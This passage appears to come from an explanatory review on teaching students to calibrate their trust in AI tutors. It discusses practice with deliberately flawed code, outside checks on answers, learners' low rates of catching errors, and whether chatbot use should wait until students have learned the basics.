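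A programming tutor called AlgoGPT, described in *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026), builds similar practice into ordinary coursework. In one mode, the student writes the code and the tutor responds with questions and hints. In the other, the student gives instructions in plain language and the tutor writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to find. The second mode resembles supervising an AI that writes code. But if every program contains a fault, the student gets no practice in deciding that a program is sound. The student could also become more suspicious of all code without getting better at finding faults.

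*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends that students repeatedly see a wider mixture of output, including answers that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the situation, and correct for the wrong reason. The review treats calibrated reliance as "a learning outcome in its own right", which means that a course should teach and assess it. It also recommends that students show they can explain, verify, modify and take responsibility for work they produce with AI. The review bases these proposals on other research and doesn't measure whether courses that adopt them make students better at judging AI output.

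Haritz and colleagues also want schools to make trust calibration an explicit goal, but by teaching how machine learning works. In their example, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then write them as code. Current lessons rarely go that far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) involved little more than using a finished model or pressing buttons.

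Their proposal is also untested as a remedy for over-reliance. It would most likely help learners recognize which kinds of task are risky. Knowing how a model learns from examples can help a student understand why it fails on unusual charts, but not whether the tutor has chosen the right statistical test.

### Outside checks and waiting until the basics are learned

Checks that don't depend on the tutor or the student's knowledge can separate right answers from wrong ones far better than any wording. Suppose a student redoes the tutor's sums on a calculator. The results disagree with 95% of the wrong sums and, because of typing slips, 1% of the right ones. If the tutor gets 10% of its sums wrong, a sum that fails this check has a 91% chance of being wrong, and one that passes has a 0.6% chance.

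Most checks cover only part of an answer. Learners can use a calculator to check the arithmetic but not the choice of formula. They can look up what a term means in a textbook, or compare a final result with a worked answer, though the worked answer may use a different method from the tutor's. A program's tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. A teacher can judge all of this and also notice that a student has asked the wrong question, but is seldom available when the student needs to check.

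Learners can miss most errors even when they have the means to check. In Li and colleagues' statistics lesson, learners reported only about 15% of the errors, although they had a textbook, search engines and a small payment for each report. The shorter answers in the later experiment didn't lead learners to use such resources more often either. This fits the account in which learners weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because a learner who sees nothing wrong with an answer expects little benefit from looking it up. Exercises can remove this choice by requiring students to find the relevant textbook page, or to run a test before they submit their work.

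In the article from Stevens Institute of Technology, Tiffany Li suggests holding chatbots back until students have learned the basics. This would work by raising the detection rate, the share of a tutor's errors that students catch. If a tutor is wrong 10% of the time, a beginner who catches 15% of its errors will accept 8 or 9 wrong answers in every 100, while a student who has learned enough to catch 60% will accept 4. Waiting could also make students better at recognising right answers, because they would know the material.

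None of these studies tested the effect of delaying chatbot use. Li's suggestion to wait rests on the finding that errors did more harm to learners with less prior knowledge, who may also have differed in other ways. The effect of waiting would also depend on what students use in the meantime. A good textbook or a teacher could serve them better than a chatbot that makes mistakes, but no help at all might not. In the maths experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, even learners whose feedback always contained errors improved more than those who received no feedback.

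Students also become beginners again with each new topic. A student who has mastered averages and is ready to question a tutor's answers about them may know nothing about repeated measurements when the course reaches them a week later. A single start date for the whole course would therefore be too early for some topics and too late for others.
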